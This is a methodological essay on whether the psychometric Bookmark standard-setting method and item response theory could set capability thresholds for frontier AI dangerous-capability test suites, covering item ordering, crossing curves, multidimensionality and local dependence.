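# Can dangerous-capability tasks for AI be put in a stable order of difficulty? One scale, few models and the Bookmark method

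## How the Bookmark method turns an ordered list of tasks into a cut score

The Bookmark method sets the pass mark on a test. Organisers sort the questions from easiest to hardest, print them one to a page, and ask a panel of experts to find the page at which a candidate who only just deserves to pass would begin to fail. A statistical model then converts that page into a score. The method developed in American schools, where most states have used it on at least one of their tests, and has since spread to tests of laboratory skill and questionnaires about pain.

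Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, face a similar decision. They test each new model on tasks that probe for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and someone has to decide how strong a result calls for extra safeguards. The Bookmark method is an attractive way to set that threshold, but it works only if the tasks keep the same order of difficulty from one model to the next, which nobody can take for granted.

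Psychometricians distinguish a standard from a cut score. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, uses "standard" to mean a description of what people at a certain level should know and be able to do. A cut score is the point on the test's scale that separates one category of performance from the next. In the South Carolina Department of Education's *2017 Grade 3 Reading SC READY Standard Setting Report* (2017), the standard for the lowest category of third-grade readers is that they "substantially fail to demonstrate third-grade reading proficiency". A panel then used three rounds of the Bookmark method to recommend the matching cut score.

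The panel's judgement creates the cut score, and Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, warn against thinking of the panel as searching for one that already exists. The panel only recommends a score, and a state board or licensing agency decides.

Before 1996 the usual tool was the Angoff method, in which each panelist imagines a minimally competent candidate and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. People find this hard. Cizek and colleagues recount that the psychologists Impara and Plake found that even teachers who knew both the test and the pupils were not very accurate. Lewis, Mitzel and Green presented the Bookmark method as an alternative at a conference in Phoenix in 1996. It was developed at the testing company CTB/McGraw-Hill, whose *Technical Report for Bookmark Standard Setting* (2007),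 prepared for Oregon, carries a copyright notice for the procedure itself. The method uses data to order the questions by difficulty beforehand, so that each panelist makes only one judgement per pass mark. Cizek and colleagues compare this to a classic perception experiment in which the experimenter slowly strengthens a signal and the subject reports when they notice a change.

### Calibration and item location

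The sorting starts with a sample of test-takers who sit the test under the same conditions. Analysts record who passed which question ("item", in the trade) and fit a model from item response theory, a family of statistical models that give the chance of passing an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a given test-taker passes a given item. θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, which can't be observed directly and has to be inferred, so psychometricians call its scale latent. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and analysts often set them so that the sample's abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale. When θ equals b, the exponent is zero and P is one half. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply P rises around that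 point. The larger a is, the smaller the gain in ability needed to turn likely failure into likely success. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets.

The original Bookmark papers started from a three-parameter model, which has an extra term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and then set that term to zero. Cizek and colleagues also print a constant of 1.7 in front of a. This constant only rescales a, so the form above includes it in a.

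Calibration means estimating a and b for every item from the pattern of passes and failures. Software searches for the values that make the observed pattern most probable, while the test-takers' abilities are also unknown. This takes many responses from people spread across the range of ability, which state testing provides. The California Department of Education's technical report on the 2024–25 school tests describes a two-parameter model with a single ability per subject. A consortium of states calibrated the original items in a large field trial in 2013–14, every eligible public-school pupil in California takes part in the testing, and developers try out new questions by embedding them in the live tests.

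According to the same technical report, the department did no psychometric analysis of the paper versions of the tests because too few pupils took them, about 21 per version on average and never more than 61. Researchers have used the Bookmark method with far fewer people than a state can test. Yousefi Afrashteh (2021), in *Comparison of the validity of bookmark and Angoff standard setting methods*, worked with 190 laboratory-science graduates and 32 items. But evaluators of frontier AI can test a few dozen models at best, so their samples are much closer in size to those for California's paper tests than to that study's or those for the state's other tests.

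Once an item has its a and b, analysts choose a response probability, RP for short: the chance of success that counts as "being able to do" the item. The item's location is the ability at which a test-taker passes it with exactly that probability. Setting P equal to RP in the formula above and solving for θ gives

location = b + ln(RP / (1 − RP)) / a

where ln is the natural logarithm. Most programmes use two thirds (or 0.67). The fraction RP / (1 − RP) is then 2, its logarithm is 0.693, and the location lies 0.693/a above the difficulty. At an RP of one half the logarithm is zero and location and difficulty coincide.

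Researchers have recommended different response probabilities. Huynh argued in 2000 for the value at which an item carries the most statistical information, and found this to be 0.67 for the two-parameter model. In 2003, Wang preferred 0.50 for a simpler model in which all items discriminate equally. Cizek and colleagues leave open whether panelists can apply one value better than another.

Items in the booklet should be ordered by location, but the sample booklet in Cizek and colleagues' module orders them by difficulty alone. Question 16, on page 32, has a location of 1.425. Question 6, on page 33, has a higher difficulty value but a location of only 0.728, because it discriminates much more sharply. A panelist who moved the bookmark from page 32 to page 33 would therefore lower the pass mark by about 0.7, which is more than half a standard deviation if the scale has the usual unit.

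### The panel and its bookmarks

Panelists need a shared picture of the borderline candidate before they open the booklet. *Observation and Report on North Carolina End-of Grade (3-8), End-of-Course* (Cizek, 2019) describes a July 2019 workshop in North Carolina where teachers spent most of the first day writing descriptions of what pupils at each level can do, and part of the second describing "threshold students", who have barely entered a level. The 58 educators on the general mathematics tests then read their ordered item booklets and noted beside each item what a pupil would have to know to solve it. The organisers had planned for them to sit a released test first, but dropped this because many had probably seen it. Cizek, who observed the workshop, wasn't sure that sampling a few booklet items gave them the same feel for the test's difficulty as sitting a full test.

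Some organisers have the panel practise on an everyday topic first. In *Defining chronic pain impact levels*, people living with chronic pain placed bookmarks in a series of desserts that ran from plain to extra fancy before they set the cut scores for a pain questionnaire.

Panelists put the bookmark on the first page where the borderline candidate's chance of success falls below the response probability, which North Carolina set at one half. A booklet can take several bookmarks if the test has several levels. A question worth more than one point has a separate page for each point, with a sample answer that earned it. Panels usually go through three rounds. In a typical agenda, published by the California Department of Education for a 2014 workshop, panelists place bookmarks alone in round one, discuss them with their table before round two, and hear from the whole room, with supporting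 data, before round three.

That workshop belonged to Smarter Balanced, a consortium of states with common tests in English and mathematics, and its results suggest how much a cut score can depend on who is judging. According to Smarter Balanced's *Achievement Level Setting Final Report* (2015), 482 people took part in person, while 2,660 others each entered a single cut score online. For third-grade mathematics, the online panel recommended a cut score of 409 points for the third of four levels, which 53.7% of pupils would have reached. The in-person panel ended on 436, which 38.9% would have reached. For fourth-grade English the two groups nearly agreed, at 468 and 470. The in-person panelists had seen the online results and had three rounds to think, so the gap in mathematics isn't purely random, but it shows that the statistics alone don't determine the cut score. *Setting a standard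 for low reading proficiency* lists things that can move a Bookmark cut score, including the panel's training, the wording of the level descriptions, the response probability, and the number and range of items.

The last step converts each panelist's bookmark to the location of the marked item and, in Cizek and colleagues' procedure, averages those locations to get the cut score. In their example, twelve panelists review a 50-point reading test. Seven marked page 6, three marked page 5 and two marked page 2. Cizek and colleagues report an average ability of −1.594, which they translate into 15.25 points, although the twelve values they print average closer to −1.65.

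Bookmarks on page 6 give a pass mark of about 15 points, well above the five or six a reader might expect, because a candidate at that ability also has some chance of success on every later page. The pass mark is the sum of the candidate's chances over the whole test.

### A worked example with five tasks

The example below uses five harmless office tasks, with invented difficulties and discriminations in place of calibration results. The response probability is two thirds.

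| Task | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) | Location | Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of names | −1.5 | 1.4 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Convert a table of temperatures | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Write a program that solves sudoku puzzles | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Find the wrong formula in a large spreadsheet | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.59 | 4 |
| Draw up a school timetable without clashes | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.29 | 5 |

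For the sudoku task, 0.693 divided by 1.4 is 0.495, and adding the difficulty of 0.5 gives 0.995, which rounds to 1.00. The spreadsheet task has a lower difficulty than the sudoku task but comes after it in the booklet because its discrimination is low, so going from an even chance of success to a two-thirds chance takes a large increase in ability.

Seven panelists now imagine an assistant just good enough to work unsupervised. After three rounds, five have their bookmark on page 3 and two on page 4. The cut score is the average of five locations of 0.995 and two of 1.586, or 1.16. To express it as a number of tasks, we put θ = 1.16 into the formula for each task and add up the chances of success. In page order these are 0.98, 0.85, 0.72, 0.62 and 0.39, which total about 3.6. A pass mark counted in whole tasks has to be three or four, and neither matches the panel's judgement exactly.

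The example also shows a weakness that is harder to see in a longer booklet. The five panelists who marked page 3 judged that their borderline assistant has at least a two-thirds chance of succeeding at the task on page 2 and less than that on page 3. Any ability between 0.09 and 1.00 fits this judgement. The rule above uses the top of that interval. A rule based on the last page before the bookmark would use the bottom, and the same seven judgements would then give a cut score of 0.35 instead of 1.16.

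Wyse identifies such gaps between items as one of two sources of bias in cut scores, the other being panelists who contradict themselves. He measured how large the bias could be on pilot data from the 2005 National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of pupils, which used a Bookmark variant called Mapmark that Schulz and Mitzel describe. The bias could be large for individual panelists. For the group, it made little difference to the share of pupils above the highest cut, and rather more at the two lower cuts. A national mathematics assessment has many items to fill the scale, whereas a set of long, expensive tasks for AI models may leave wide gaps in it.

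### From pupils to AI models

A hazard suite is a set of tasks meant to measure an AI model's dangerous capabilities, usually in biology, cyber attack or autonomous operation. A cyber suite, for example, might contain practice systems, each with a planted weakness, and the model passes a task if it finds and uses the weakness.

A language model by itself only produces text. To work through a task with many steps, it needs software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, for example by passing its commands to a computer and returning the output. The "test-taker" in a hazard suite is therefore a model together with its scaffold, and two teams using different scaffolds can get different scores from the same model.

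Evaluators' choices also affect results on much simpler tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, the researchers wrote their own standing instructions to keep models' answers in a form they could score. They re-collected answers that had been cut off by the length limit until fewer than 10% of a model's responses on a benchmark were unusable, and they discarded results in which more than 75% were unusable. School tests also have such conditions, but a single testing authority sets them for everyone.

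A capability trigger is a stated level of measured capability at which a developer or regulator must act, for example by adding security or holding back a release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call these levels capability thresholds and compare them with two alternatives. Thresholds on computing power are easy to check early in development but are a poor measure of danger. Thresholds on risk itself, such as a maximum increase in the chance of a damaging attack, are the most principled, but estimates of that risk are still very unreliable. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

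Their advice leaves somebody with the awkward job of deciding at which measured capability the risk becomes too great. Koessler and colleagues propose basing this decision on risk models, which trace the path from a capability to a harm. The Bookmark method would make the judgement concrete. A panel of, say, security engineers would be given a description of a model that only just warrants safeguards. They would read the tasks in a cyber suite from easiest to hardest and mark the page where that model would begin to fail. A pass rate of 60% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the suite, but a bookmark ties the cut score to particular tasks that experts can read and argue about, and an outsider can ask why it isn't two pages earlier.

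People who write triggers could also use several bookmarks to mark several tiers of safeguard. An attack with stages could appear on several pages, as partial-credit questions do in school tests. Because the cut score is a point on the latent scale, it could in principle stay in use after the tasks that produced it are retired. California still reports pupils' scores on the scale from the 2013–14 field trial, and newer questions are linked to that scale after being trialled. Hazard suites need new tasks linked in a similar way whenever existing ones leak into training data or become too easy.

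The response probability (RP) would probably have to be lower for dangerous-capability tasks. Success two times in three is a sensible meaning of "can do it" for a pupil, but an attacker who can run a model over and over may need only one success in ten. The location formula allows an RP of one tenth, but in the worked example this would move the spreadsheet task from page 4 to page 1, with a location of −4.19, ahead even of sorting names. The spreadsheet task's chance of success changes so slowly with ability that weak performers still manage it now and then. Its curve crosses that of the sorting task, so which of the two counts as harder depends on the RP chosen.

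A search of preprints found no published use of the Bookmark method on AI tasks, though one search can't rule it out. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies psychometric ideas to AI tests, but it does so to check whether tests of the same thing agree and tests of different things give different results. Studies in which experts estimate risk from the security challenges in the Cybench benchmark are closer to the Bookmark method, but they don't place a bookmark on a calibrated scale.

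Anyone who tried it would have to satisfy two conditions that state testing can mostly assume. The formula has a single θ, so one ability has to account for a model's results across the whole suite. If finding a flaw in code and carrying out a long plan are separate skills, and models have them in different proportions, a suite that mixes the two has no single order of difficulty, and the page a panelist marks will mean different things for different models.

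The order also has to be well estimated. Each task's estimated difficulty has an error that shrinks as more test-takers attempt the task, and with few test-takers, neighbouring tasks can easily swap places by chance. The panelists would have no way of noticing, because they take it on trust that the task on page 4 is harder than the one on page 3.

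## When a set of tasks has a single order of difficulty

The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, guarantees that tasks have one order of difficulty, unlike the less strict two-parameter formula behind an ordered item booklet. It gives every item the same discrimination, so items differ only in difficulty. The curves that plot success against ability are then copies of one another, shifted left or right, and never cross. A task that is easier than another for a weak test-taker is therefore also easier for a strong one. Under this model, the location formula adds the same amount to every difficulty, so the booklet keeps its order at any response probability.

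### Curves that cross

The guarantee no longer holds when tasks differ in discrimination. Suppose task A has discrimination 2 and difficulty 0, and task B has discrimination 0.5 and difficulty −0.3. A might be a programming exercise that nearly every competent programmer can do and hardly anyone else can. B might be a puzzle that people sometimes solve by luck on the first try and that experts sometimes fail.

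| Ability (θ) | Chance of passing A | Chance of passing B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 30% |
| −1 | 12% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 88% | 66% |
| 2 | 98% | 76% |

B is easier than A for everyone with an ability below 0.1 and harder for everyone above it. At a response probability of one half, B comes first in the booklet, because its location is −0.3 and A's is 0. At two thirds, A comes first, because its location is 0.35 and B's is 1.09. The order switches at a response probability of about 55%, where the two curves cross.

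Any two items with different discriminations cross exactly once, at the ability

θ = (a₁b₁ − a₂b₂) / (a₁ − a₂)

A crossing matters little if no test-taker is near it. Among the five office tasks in the worked example, sorting names and finding the wrong spreadsheet formula cross at −2.44, where an assistant has a 21% chance of succeeding at either. The sudoku and spreadsheet tasks cross at 0.67, about half a unit below the panel's cut score of 1.16. Which of these two tasks is harder depends on which side of 0.67 an assistant is on, and assistants on both sides could plausibly be in the group whose status the panel is trying to settle.

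Several researchers have warned that the order of items in a booklet can change with the response probability unless the organisers scale the test with the Rasch model. One of them, Beretvas, compared item locations under different models in 2004.

In *On Choosing a Model for Measuring*, Wilson (2003) argues, roughly, for using the Rasch model for everything. He starts from a "construct map", a line with people on one side and tasks on the other. His example is a health questionnaire about physical activities, which range from bathing and dressing to running and heavy lifting. The map is meaningful only if the distance between two activities is the same for a frail patient as for a fit one. Only models with a constant slope meet that requirement, and Wilson wants test developers to write items that satisfy it.

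He also describes the opposing strategy, "fit the data", which takes the items as given and looks for the model that best describes the responses. One of his reviewers remarked that ability estimates from the two kinds of model correlate at about 0.98, and asked how much was lost by using the more complex one. That is a fair point about ranking people, but it is less relevant to the Bookmark method, which depends on where the items fall. Two models can rank people almost identically and still put the items on pages 12 and 13 in a different order.

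Wilson's strategy is also harder to follow for a suite of dangerous-capability tasks. A school-test developer can replace an item that has an odd slope. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities choose tasks because they resemble steps towards a real harm. If they dropped every task with an unusual slope, the suite would fit the Rasch model better but might represent the danger less well. If they kept those tasks and fitted the Rasch model anyway, the booklet would list the tasks in a single order that would be wrong for some of the AI models.

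### Testing whether an order holds for everyone

The booklet needs a property that psychometricians call invariant item ordering. A set of items has it if their order of difficulty is the same at every level of ability, with ties allowed. For pass/fail items, this means the curves don't cross. Sijtsma and Junker showed in *A survey of theory and methods of invariant item ordering* (1996) that only models with non-crossing curves imply it.

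*A Taxonomy of IRT Models for Ordering Persons and Items* (Sijtsma and Hemker, 2000) covers ten models for pass/fail items. In all ten, a higher total score indicates higher ability, but only three guarantee an invariant item order. Two of the three are Rasch's model and Robert Mokken's double monotonicity model. Mokken's model requires every item's curve to rise with ability and no two curves to cross, but leaves their exact shape open. Mokken scaling, the family of methods that grew out of his work, is therefore well suited to checking an order without first assuming a formula for the curves.

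People often assume a single order of difficulty without checking it. Ligtvoet (2010), in *Essays on Invariant Item Ordering*, gives the example of children's intelligence tests, which present questions from easiest to hardest. Older children skip the first few, and a child stops after, say, three failures in a row. Both rules assume that the order is the same for every child, and he writes that test users are often unaware that nobody has verified this. The usual evidence is that more children passed question 5 than question 6, but that describes the group's average, and question 6 could still be easier for a sizeable minority. A Bookmark panel makes the same inference from group to individual when it assumes that a candidate who fails at page 20 will do even worse on page 25.

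Ligtvoet's check compares items in pairs. For each pair, the analyst groups test-takers by their total score on all the other items, a rough measure of ability, and compares the difficulty of the two items within each group. The pair fails if the item that is easier overall is harder in some group, by more than a set margin and by more than chance would explain. The analyst removes the item with the most failures and repeats the check on the rest.

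The method needs many test-takers. Ligtvoet simulated samples of 200, 433 and 800 people answering items with several score levels. The check wrongly rejected an invariant order in about 27% of cases on average with 200 people, and in about 8.5% with 800. Across all conditions, it caught real violations about 69% of the time. An evaluator who sorted thirty models into five equal groups by total score would have only six in each, too few for a one-task difference within a group to be evidence of a real difference.

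A companion statistic, the coefficient HT, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the individual test-takers' results agree with the overall order. Ligtvoet gives two sets of three items, one with crossing curves and one without, that both have an HT of about 0.50, so HT is informative only after the pairwise check has found no crossings.

His most discouraging result concerns a stricter definition, which rules out ties and requires the curves to be far enough apart for the data to distinguish them. He found that no more than six items can meet it at realistic sample sizes. The most informative test-takers are those at the extremes of ability, where a typical sample has the fewest people. An ordered item booklet usually has dozens of pages, so much of its order must rest on a fitted model rather than on direct demonstration that, say, page 14 is harder than page 13 for everyone.

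### Two abilities

Everything so far assumes a single ability. With two, even equal discriminations on paper can't rescue the order. The usual extension of the two-parameter formula, associated with the American psychometrician Mark Reckase, is

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on them, and d sets how easy the item is overall. As before, σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

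Suppose a suite has a knowledge task, with a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0 and d = −1, and an agentic task, which requires a long series of actions, with a₁ = 0, a₂ = 2 and d = −1. The tasks have the same slope and the same d but draw on different abilities. An AI model with the profile (1, 0) is strong on knowledge and average at acting. It has a σ(1), or 73%, chance of passing the knowledge task and a σ(−1), or 27%, chance of passing the agentic task. For a model with the profile (0, 1), these chances are reversed. Neither model is better overall, and no order of difficulty holds for both.

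The calibration will still produce a single order of difficulty. If the sample contains twenty models of the first profile and ten of the second, the expected pass rates are 58% on the knowledge task and 42% on the agentic one, so the knowledge task goes earlier in the booklet. With ten of the first and twenty of the second, the agentic task goes earlier. The order changes only because the evaluators happened to test a different mix of models, since the tasks and the individual models are the same.

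Testing companies face this problem when they compare groups of pupils. Ackerman and Ma (2025) note in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective* that an item can function differently in two groups when items measure different mixes of abilities and those abilities are distributed differently in each group. Testing companies run a standard analysis for this, but they have far more pupils in each group than there are frontier models.

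One task is easier than another for a given model when its sum in the formula is larger. The two sums are equal along a straight line in the plane of the two abilities, and the order of the tasks reverses from one side of the line to the other. In the example the line is θ₁ = θ₂, so the knowledge task is easier for any model whose knowledge exceeds its skill at acting, however strong or weak the model is overall. Two tasks keep the same order across the whole plane only if their discriminations match on both abilities, which is the Rasch condition extended to two dimensions.

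The order is still stable if every test-taker lies on the same side of each line where two tasks are equally hard. Suppose AI models gain knowledge and agentic skill together, with agentic skill always a little behind. The knowledge task is then easier for every existing model, and a single scale describes the results well even though two abilities produced them. Whether a suite has a single order therefore depends on both the tasks and the population of models. A model trained in an unusual way could fall on the other side of a line, and the order would then be wrong for that model without warning. Factor analyses of AI benchmark results, which estimate how many abilities underlie the scores, provide evidence on how closely the two abilities rise together.

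Feuerstahler and Wilson (2021), in *Scale Alignment in the Between-Item Multidimensional Partial Credit Model*, propose a way to put all the items of a test in one order of difficulty when each item measures one of several abilities. Rasch models give a unique item order within each ability but none across abilities. In one version of their method, the analyst fits the data twice, once with several abilities and once with a single one, then stretches and shifts each ability's scale until its items have the same average difficulty and spread as in the single-ability fit.

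This convention is sensible for comparing a pupil's algebra with the same pupil's geometry, but it doesn't make the order hold for every test-taker. Under Feuerstahler and Wilson's criterion, items with the same pass rate should get the same difficulty whichever ability they measure, so the combined order follows the pass rates. In the example with thirty models, the aligned list would put the knowledge task first for one mix of models and the agentic task first for the other.

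### What a single scale recovers

Many tests measure more than one ability but report a single score. Liao, Bolt and Kim explain in *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement* that a one-ability model fitted to two-ability data recovers a weighted blend of the two, which psychometricians call the reference composite. The weights come from the items' discriminations. If most of the items, or the most discriminating ones, depend on algebra, the scale mostly measures algebra.

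The mix of tasks in a hazard suite therefore partly determines what "capability" means. An evaluator who adds fifty short knowledge questions to ten long agentic tasks will probably get a scale that ranks models by knowledge. The agentic tasks would then look like poor items, because success on them is only loosely related to that scale. Their low estimated discriminations would also push them towards the back of the booklet when tasks are ordered at a response probability of two thirds.

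The blend of abilities can also change along the scale. Liao and colleagues simulated 10,000 test-takers on 40 items, 20 for each of two abilities, and fitted the two-parameter model with a single ability. When the two groups of items were equally hard, the blend was about half and half throughout the scale. When the items for the second ability were much harder and the abilities had a correlation of 0.7, the weights were about 0.62 for the first ability and 0.36 for the second in the lower half of the scale, and about 0.35 and 0.62 in the upper half.

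Liao and colleagues found a similar shift in reading test results from over 75,000 children in a large American study. The test's 20 items ranged in difficulty from naming letters to filling in blanks in sentences. The easy items depended on recognising letters and the hard ones on decoding words. From the lower half of the fitted scale to the upper half, the weight on letter recognition fell from about 0.44 to 0.16, and the weight on decoding rose from 0.72 to 0.92.

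Hazard suites could easily have this structure, since quick factual questions tend to be easy and long practical exercises hard. A panel that placed two bookmarks, one for moderate safeguards and one for strict ones, might then be setting the first on a scale that mostly measures knowledge and the second on one that mostly measures agentic skill. It is debatable whether this is a defect. Liao and colleagues cite Carlson, who holds that a single scale can still be useful if the items and the test-takers' abilities lie close to the same curved path. Growth in a school subject may be like that, because pupils learn letters before they decode words. For the same to be true of AI, models would have to acquire knowledge before the ability to use it over long tasks, and future models would have to follow the same order.

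Liao and colleagues also found that the two-parameter formula misfits such data in a predictable way, because it allows each item only one discrimination. Easy items discriminate well among weak test-takers and poorly among strong ones, and hard items do the reverse. A more flexible model, whose curves can bend, fitted better, but it has more quantities to estimate for each item. A sample of 10,000 test-takers is large enough for that, but thirty is too few.

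It is hard to tell from test data how many abilities a test measures, even with plenty of data, as Ackerman, Gierl and Walker (2003) show in *Using Multidimensional Item Response Theory to Evaluate Educational and Psychological Tests*. They analysed the results of 6,000 pupils on a 35-question mathematics test for ninth-graders in Alberta. Two experienced reviewers judged that all the questions measured general mathematical ability and that six also measured spatial ability. A cluster analysis, which groups questions with similar response patterns, never put the six in a group of their own. A second method, DETECT, also failed to put them together. It gave an index of 0.13, just above the 0.10 below which analysts may treat a test as measuring one ability.

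Ackerman and colleagues warn that traditional factor analysis can group items by similar difficulty rather than shared ability. A suite of easy knowledge questions and hard agentic tasks might therefore show two factors because the tasks require different abilities or only because they differ in difficulty. They add that cluster analysis always returns clusters, even when the data have only one dimension, and they recommend first reading each item closely to see what it demands. For hazard suites, security engineers can do this by grouping tasks according to the skills they need before anyone runs a model on them.

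If the tasks sort into two or three groups, evaluators could calibrate each group separately and give the panel a booklet for each. Leucht and Miller (1992), in *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests*, tried a two-stage approach like this on simulated data and report more robust estimates with almost no loss of fit. The drawback for AI is that each booklet would have fewer tasks, and so wider gaps in difficulty between neighbouring pages.

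### Tasks that share material

Long tasks strain another assumption of item response theory, called local independence. It holds that once the model has accounted for ability, a test-taker's result on one item carries no information about the result on another. Reading tests routinely violate this assumption because they ask several questions about one passage, and a pupil who misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Bao and Mislevy, in *Assessing Local Item Dependence in Building Explanation Tasks*, note that assessments commonly ask a number of questions about a shared stimulus, and that this casts doubt on the assumption.

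Tasks in a hazard suite can share more than test questions about the same passage do. Several tasks may use the same practice network or the same unusual software tool, and a model that can't operate the tool fails all of them. If an evaluator splits one long exercise into five stages and scores each as an item, a model that gets stuck at stage two usually can't attempt stage three. The five results then provide much less information than five independent results would.

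DeMars (2006) compared ways of handling such clusters in simulated and real data. When analysts ignored the clustering, they overstated the test's reliability somewhat, made larger errors in the items' difficulties, and underestimated the items' discriminations. Underestimating a task's discrimination changes its place in the booklet, because the location formula uses the discrimination. Suppose a task has a difficulty of 1 and a true discrimination of 1.5, and the analyst estimates the discrimination at 1.0. At a response probability of two thirds, the location moves from 1.46 to 1.69. At one tenth, it moves from −0.46 to −1.20. The same error therefore shifts the location about three times as far at the low response probability that suits dangerous capabilities. Because the tasks in a cluster all have this bias, they move through the booklet together.

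According to Noventa and Kelava, local dependence remains an open problem after psychometricians have spent forty years producing tests and corrections for it. Local dependence also complicates the idea of an invariant order. *Investigating the Invariant Ordering of Clustered Items Using Nonparametric Item Response Theory* describes the standard definition of invariant ordering as of limited use for clustered items and instead offers a weak and a strong form of ordering among clusters. Ordering clusters might suit hazard suites better than ordering single tasks, since experts may find it easier to agree that one practice network is harder than another than to rank every stage within both. Placing a bookmark between clusters would be a coarser judgement because there would be fewer places to put it.

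### How far the order moved on a reading test

The most relevant evidence on how often these failures of order matter with human test-takers comes from a reanalysis of a Bookmark exercise on a test built around reading passages. The organisers had used the Rasch model to arrange the booklet. The researchers recalculated every item's location with two other models. The three-parameter model allows for unequal discriminations and lucky guesses. The bifactor model accounts for local dependence directly, by making each item depend on one general ability and on a factor specific to its passage.

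All three models gave very similar orders once the researchers left out the items with high difficulty and low discrimination. This is the best human evidence against the worries above, because the test had both unequal slopes and shared passages, and for most of the test they hardly changed the order of items in the booklet.

The panel's experts disagreed about the correct order of the items, but a better statistical model wouldn't have settled their arguments, because the items they argued about most weren't the ones whose positions differed most between models. They disagreed partly because the description of the passing standard mixed the difficulty of the passages with the difficulty of the questions. A panel reading a cyber suite might be confused in the same way if its description of the borderline AI model referred to both the complexity of the target network and the steps of the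 attack.

The location formula shows why hard items with low discrimination are the ones that move. At a response probability of two thirds, a task with a discrimination of 0.3 has a location 2.31 above its difficulty. If the estimate of the discrimination rises to 0.4, the gap shrinks to 1.73, so the task's location falls by 0.58. The same increase for a task with a discrimination of 1.5 lowers its location by only 0.03. The problem is worse for hard items because few test-takers are able enough to provide information about them.

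Hazard tasks may well resemble these troublesome items. Evaluators deliberately include tasks that current models mostly fail, because a suite that every model passes gives no warning. Some of those tasks probably also discriminate poorly. Success may depend on one obscure fact, or on whether the model happens to try the right approach early. In either case, a middling model would sometimes pass a task that a strong one fails.

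For long tasks, though, we might expect the opposite. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, it succeeds about 35% of the time when it is 90% reliable at each step, and about 60% of the time when it is 95% reliable. A modest gain in reliability produces a large gain in success, which is what high discrimination looks like. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the model can't recover from a mistake, though real agents often can. Still, it suggests that hard hazard tasks could be a mixture of long procedural exercises and one-trick puzzles, and that only the long exercises have a fairly secure place in the order.

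If many of the hardest tasks are puzzles, the result from the reading test offers little reassurance. The agreement there came from setting the awkward items aside, which does little harm in a school test because the pass mark usually falls among questions of middling difficulty. A bookmark for strict safeguards would probably fall near the back of the booklet, among the hardest tasks. If evaluators set those tasks aside, none would be left where the panel needs to place its bookmark.

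## How many abilities AI benchmark results reveal

A single booklet could still work for AI models if their abilities rise together closely enough to keep the tasks in nearly the same order of difficulty for every model. Several researchers have estimated how many abilities lie behind AI benchmark results, with answers ranging from one to eight. Most of them use factor analysis, a method that grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 proposal that one general intelligence explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

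### How factor analysis works

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculates how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates. Factor analysis then looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations. For a single model, the formula is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of the model's scores, f is its level on each factor, and e is the part of each score specific to that benchmark, including noise. L holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor.

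In a one-factor model with standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.72 (first and second), 0.63 (first and third) and 0.56 (second and third). If the second and third benchmarks correlated at 0.80 instead, they would have something in common that the factor misses, and the analyst would consider adding a second factor. Squaring a loading gives the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, and researchers report their average, 65%, as the variance explained.

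One factor can explain a high share of the variance and still not be enough, because the leftover correlations may follow a pattern. Analysts use fit measures to check for this. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the mismatch between the correlations the factors imply and the observed ones. Values below 0.06 count as a close fit, and values above 0.10 as a poor one. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the factors fit the data than a model in which the benchmarks are unrelated. It runs from 0 to 1, and analysts usually want at least 0.95.

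Analysts also need a rule for when to stop adding factors. In parallel analysis, which Horn introduced in 1965, they generate random tables of the same size and keep a factor only if it accounts for more variance than its counterpart in the random data. Kaiser's older rule, which keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than one average benchmark, is simpler but tends to keep too many factors.

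Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which doesn't separate the variance that benchmarks have in common from the variance specific to each. The percentages it gives are therefore larger. For the three benchmarks above, the largest component would account for 76% of the variance instead of 65%.

### Evidence for a single ability

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 language models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks, published by Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks measure much the same thing.

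Their own new tests, adapted from neuropsychology, are a reason not to extend that conclusion to every kind of task. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, in which the model has to complete a grid of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with the standard average. Neither number is precise with so few models. Still, a factor that ten benchmarks share may not explain scores on a new kind of task.

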